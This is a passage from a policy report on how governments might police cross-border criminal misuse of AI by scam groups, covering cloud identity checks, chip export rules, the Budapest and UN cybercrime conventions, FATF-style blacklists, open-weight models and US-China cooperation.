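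The group's choice of model also determines who holds the evidence. While the group uses a hosted model, an American company holds its conversations, and an American prosecutor can get them with a warrant without asking anyone in the border zone. Once the group runs a model on its own machines, the evidence is stored on site, and investigators would get all of it if another armed force took the area and none of it otherwise.

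### Identity checks by cloud companies

A cloud company could be more useful at the middle stage if it knew who its customers were. Banks have had to check this for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that hackers could use.

The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. It rested partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The reporting duty would not have covered the group in the border zone, because the group runs a finished model and doesn't train large ones. The identity check would at least have required the group to give a name.

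American export rules have a different gap. They restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but the Commerce Department does not treat renting out those chips through the cloud as an export, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The Act would let the department require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. At the end of July, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a note by the law firm Freshfields, described it as still moving through Congress.

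IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank on AI policy, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Even a broad version would do little about scams, because the bill mainly targets Chinese developers who train powerful models on American chips. A scam group that needs one server could use older or weaker chips that the rules don't cover.

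The scam industry also gives reasons to doubt identity checks. Banks check their customers, but scam groups rent accounts from people who passed. The brokers who supply those accounts could also sell verified cloud accounts. Checks would not have stopped Storm-2139, which used keys stolen from genuine customers. A group could also rent from a company in a country that doesn't require the checks.

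Still, renting an identity costs money and takes time, so the group needs longer to return after each shutdown. It also gives police a real person to question. Banks' identity checks remain useful despite mule accounts, and cloud providers' checks will probably be about as useful.

### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on computer crime. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew it up and opened it to other countries. Countries that join must criminalise a common list of acts, give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help one another. By June 2026, 82 countries had joined, according to the Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

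The treaty has also influenced countries outside it. The Council of Europe (2026) counts 134 states whose computer-crime laws were broadly in line with it by December 2025. This alignment removes much of the dual criminality problem for hacking and online fraud, though dual criminality was the deciding issue in few of the extraditions in the compound cases.

The convention's newer Second Additional Protocol addresses the disappearing logs by letting police in one member country ask a service provider in another directly for an account holder's details, without going through both governments. This could matter a good deal for AI misuse, because the first thing an investigator wants from an AI company is the name behind an account. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and Costa Rica became the fourth country to ratify it in the spring of 2026 (Council of Europe, *Cybercrime@CoE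 Update*, 2026).

According to the same update, creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child abuse images is a crime under the Council of Europe's conventions. Police still need matching national laws, which Europol found lacking during Operation Cumberland. On AI more generally, the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records only a draft study, which members gave a working group until the end of October 2026 to finish. The members also noted a proposal to discuss scam centres at their next meeting, several years after the compounds became widely known.

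### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia pressed for a global alternative, and the UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures and three ratifications, with 40 ratifications needed before it takes effect. The convention opened for signature in October 2025, and at three ratifications in thirteen months, it would take about fourteen years to reach 40. This is not a forecast, because ratifications tend to come in bunches, but GI-TOC had expected the convention to reach 40 fairly quickly.

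The list of signatories is more promising than the list of ratifications. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists Cambodia, Laos, Thailand, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as signatories. Neither Myanmar nor the United States, home to most of the companies whose evidence investigators want, had signed by September 2026.

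The convention's offences cover a good deal of AI misuse without mentioning AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, point out that the convention is technology-neutral, so an act that meets the definition of an offence counts whether or not a model helped. The convention sets out the offences in separate articles, which apply to AI misuse as follows.

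| AI misuse | Closest offence | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages written by a model | Theft or fraud through a computer system (Article 13) | Well, since it covers deceiving people online for gain |
| Forged passports and bank notices | Computer-related forgery (Article 12) | Well |
| Use of stolen keys to reach a hosted model | Illegal access (Article 7) | Well |
| Hacking with AI agents | Illegal access, interference with data or systems (Articles 7, 9 and 10) | Well |
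| AI-generated child abuse images | Child sexual abuse material (Article 14) | Partly, because a government may limit the offence to images of existing people |
| Fake nude images of real adults | Sharing intimate images without consent (Article 16) | Poorly, because the definition refers to recordings that were private when made |
| Networks of fake news sites | None | Not covered |
| Evading a country restriction | None on its own | A breach of the provider's terms, unless it also involves illegal access |

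Governments can also opt out of parts of the convention. Qatar, one of the three countries to have ratified it, has declared itself not bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it says conflict with Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same, while Azerbaijan sets no such condition.

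Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, explain that states can collect and share electronic evidence on any crime with a possible prison sentence of at least four years, well beyond the listed offences. They object that this wide scope would make it easy for governments, including intelligence agencies, to trade data. A country that punishes criticism with five years in prison could request evidence on a dissident. The wide scope is useful against scams, though, and the Stimson Center suggests that governments treat taking part in the scam industry as a serious crime even when a single fraud is small.

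Some governments already want to add a protocol to the convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. Anjum and Abdalla describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information made with AI. Under it, companies could also be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their advertising, technical support or payment services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, "extremism" and, in a catch-all clause, other harmful acts committed online.

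The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants governments to show first that the convention is insufficient, and then that no other treaty fills the gap. AI-enabled fraud would fail the first part of that test because Article 13 already covers it, but fake nude images might pass. The Chinese idea about suppliers deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because a duty on hosts and payment firms would help with the companies that scammers depend on. But if that duty were tied to an offence of spreading false information, it would make those companies act as censors.

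The rules for the convention's meetings are also unsettled. Some proposals would limit references to the situation in particular countries. Such a rule could exclude evidence like Amnesty's from Cambodia, which is almost entirely about the situation in one country.

None of these measures leads to arrests in territory a militia controls. A treaty can supply a missing legal basis and speed up requests between willing police forces, so it helps most where police lack the means to act. Governments whose officials profit from compounds can also sign it, as Cambodia's has.

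### A blacklist of countries

If treaties cannot make host countries act, governments could penalise those that refuse. The usual model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It keeps a grey list of countries under extra monitoring and a black list of countries whose transactions call for stricter checks by banks everywhere. The lists work without a treaty because banks act on them to protect themselves.

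Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed something similar for AI, modeled partly on the FATF, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international body would certify countries, rather than companies, against standards for overseeing AI. Governments would then refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries.

The FATF's record with scam compounds is discouraging. It put Myanmar on its black list in October 2022, but most of the compounds that C4ADS checked in Myawaddy were still growing in 2025. The militias there did not need Myanmar's banks. Cambodia left the grey list in February 2023, six months after buses carried workers out of Sihanoukville ahead of a police raid. The FATF had assessed Cambodia's progress on a plan to fix its money-laundering controls, not whether officials protected compounds.

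An AI blacklist would have the same weakness and a few others. A scam group exports no goods that customs officers could refuse. If the penalty were loss of access to hosted models, ordinary users in the listed country would lose access while scammers kept theirs through VPNs. The threat would matter most to a government with a legitimate technology industry, such as Vietnam's, and least to a militia.

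A list of companies looks more practical. The Section 311 rule on Huione was in effect a blacklist with one name on it. Without the host country's agreement, a few governments could draw up a shared list of cloud companies and model resellers that repeatedly ignore abuse reports. It would need regular updates, since a reseller can change its name as easily as Huione did.

### Easier or harder than scams

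People disagree about whether AI misuse will be easier to police than scam compounds. Those who expect it to be easier point to the small number of suppliers. Only a few companies offer the strongest models, and three American companies sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. A scam group, by contrast, can choose among thousands of mule accounts, dozens of guarantee marketplaces and many landlords. An AI company also sees the offence while it is happening, which no landlord does.

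Open-weight models are the main objection. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap at six to seven months.

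The value of those months depends on the crime. A provider's safeguards can keep an ability from offenders only until an open-weight model has it too. For romance scams, today's open-weight models are well beyond the ones that won volunteers' trust in Gressel's experiment, so a fraud group that loses its account can now get the same ability elsewhere. In hacking, half a year can be enough for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the stronger model before attackers have one as capable.

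The three-month figure probably overstates what the group in the house could run. The largest open-weight models generally need expensive servers, so someone with a few graphics cards has to use a smaller, weaker one. Groups that want nearly the best performance without an AI company watching will have to rent computers. This makes cloud companies more important than the usual focus on model developers suggests.

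Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day, although free alternatives existed. Many offenders stick with the easiest tool, and the AI company can see them as long as they do. Stricter bans may push scam groups to run their own servers, as the Moscow centre behind the fake news sites already did. There is therefore a case for using some of what a provider sees to identify people before it closes their accounts, although the fraud would continue for a while longer and harm more victims.

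The other objection is that AI misuse has no visible site for monitors to find. GI-TOC describes the same change in scams, where a centre can be reduced to a manager directing people who work from their own smartphones anywhere in the world.

But the compounds' visibility often did not lead to enforcement. Amnesty knew of no state intervention at most of the compounds on its list. Where officials took a share of the proceeds, it made little difference that everybody knew where the compounds were. The lack of a visible site will hinder enforcement most in countries whose police would have raided one.

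So the optimists are right about new abilities that only the strongest models have, and about users too careless or too busy to leave a hosted service. They are already mostly wrong about fraud, where the suppliers that matter are the same ones that mattered before. A group that runs its own model in a place without working police is about as hard to stop as a scam compound and much harder to find.

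### Cooperation between rivals

American rules cannot determine what safeguards the best open-weight models have, because Chinese companies make those models. Much cross-border misuse, both fraud and the resale of model access, also takes place between China and the United States. If the two governments never cooperate, offenders can live in one country and target the other.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. It is not clear that either government would ever use the channel to report a scam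 group.

GI-TOC recommends that rival governments cooperate case by case, even if they agree on little else. The action against Prince Group shows how much they can do without cooperating: the United States seized the company's bitcoin, and China took custody of its chairman, Chen. With some coordination, American prosecutors might have had Chen's testimony, and Chinese victims might have had a claim on the money.

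There are good reasons for caution about cooperation between the United States and China. Each government has mostly acted for its own citizens. An American company that passed account details to Chinese police could expose a dissident. China would be just as reluctant to hand over records of people working for its own agencies, who are responsible for some of the misuse that American AI companies report. A request about spying would fail and might end the discussions.

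China and the United States could start with fraud and child abuse images, which both punish severely, and leave out espionage. Each could send the other a small number of leads about offenders on the other's territory, with the evidence assembled, and report back on what its own police did with the leads it received. The channel would be worth setting up if it led Chinese police to arrest someone for defrauding pensioners in Ohio, or American police to do the same for victims in Fujian.
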